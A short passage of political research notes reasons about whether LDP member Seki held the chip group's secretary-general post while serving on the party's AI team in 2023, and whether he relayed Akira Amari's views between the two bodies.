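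He probably held both posts at once in 2023. The two dates are about six months apart, but the LDP usually changes such posts when it reshuffles its leadership, and the next reshuffle was in September 2023. A dated list of the chip group's officers from early 2023 would show whether he was already its secretary-general while the AI team was writing its first White Paper.

If Seki was a vice-chair of the AI team, he could have passed on Amari's views, since the two worked closely on chips. He could just as well have brought the AI team's concerns to the chip group, or kept the two jobs apart. In the August 2023 interview, Seki talked about factories, engineers and subsidies, and neither he nor Amari mentioned AI.
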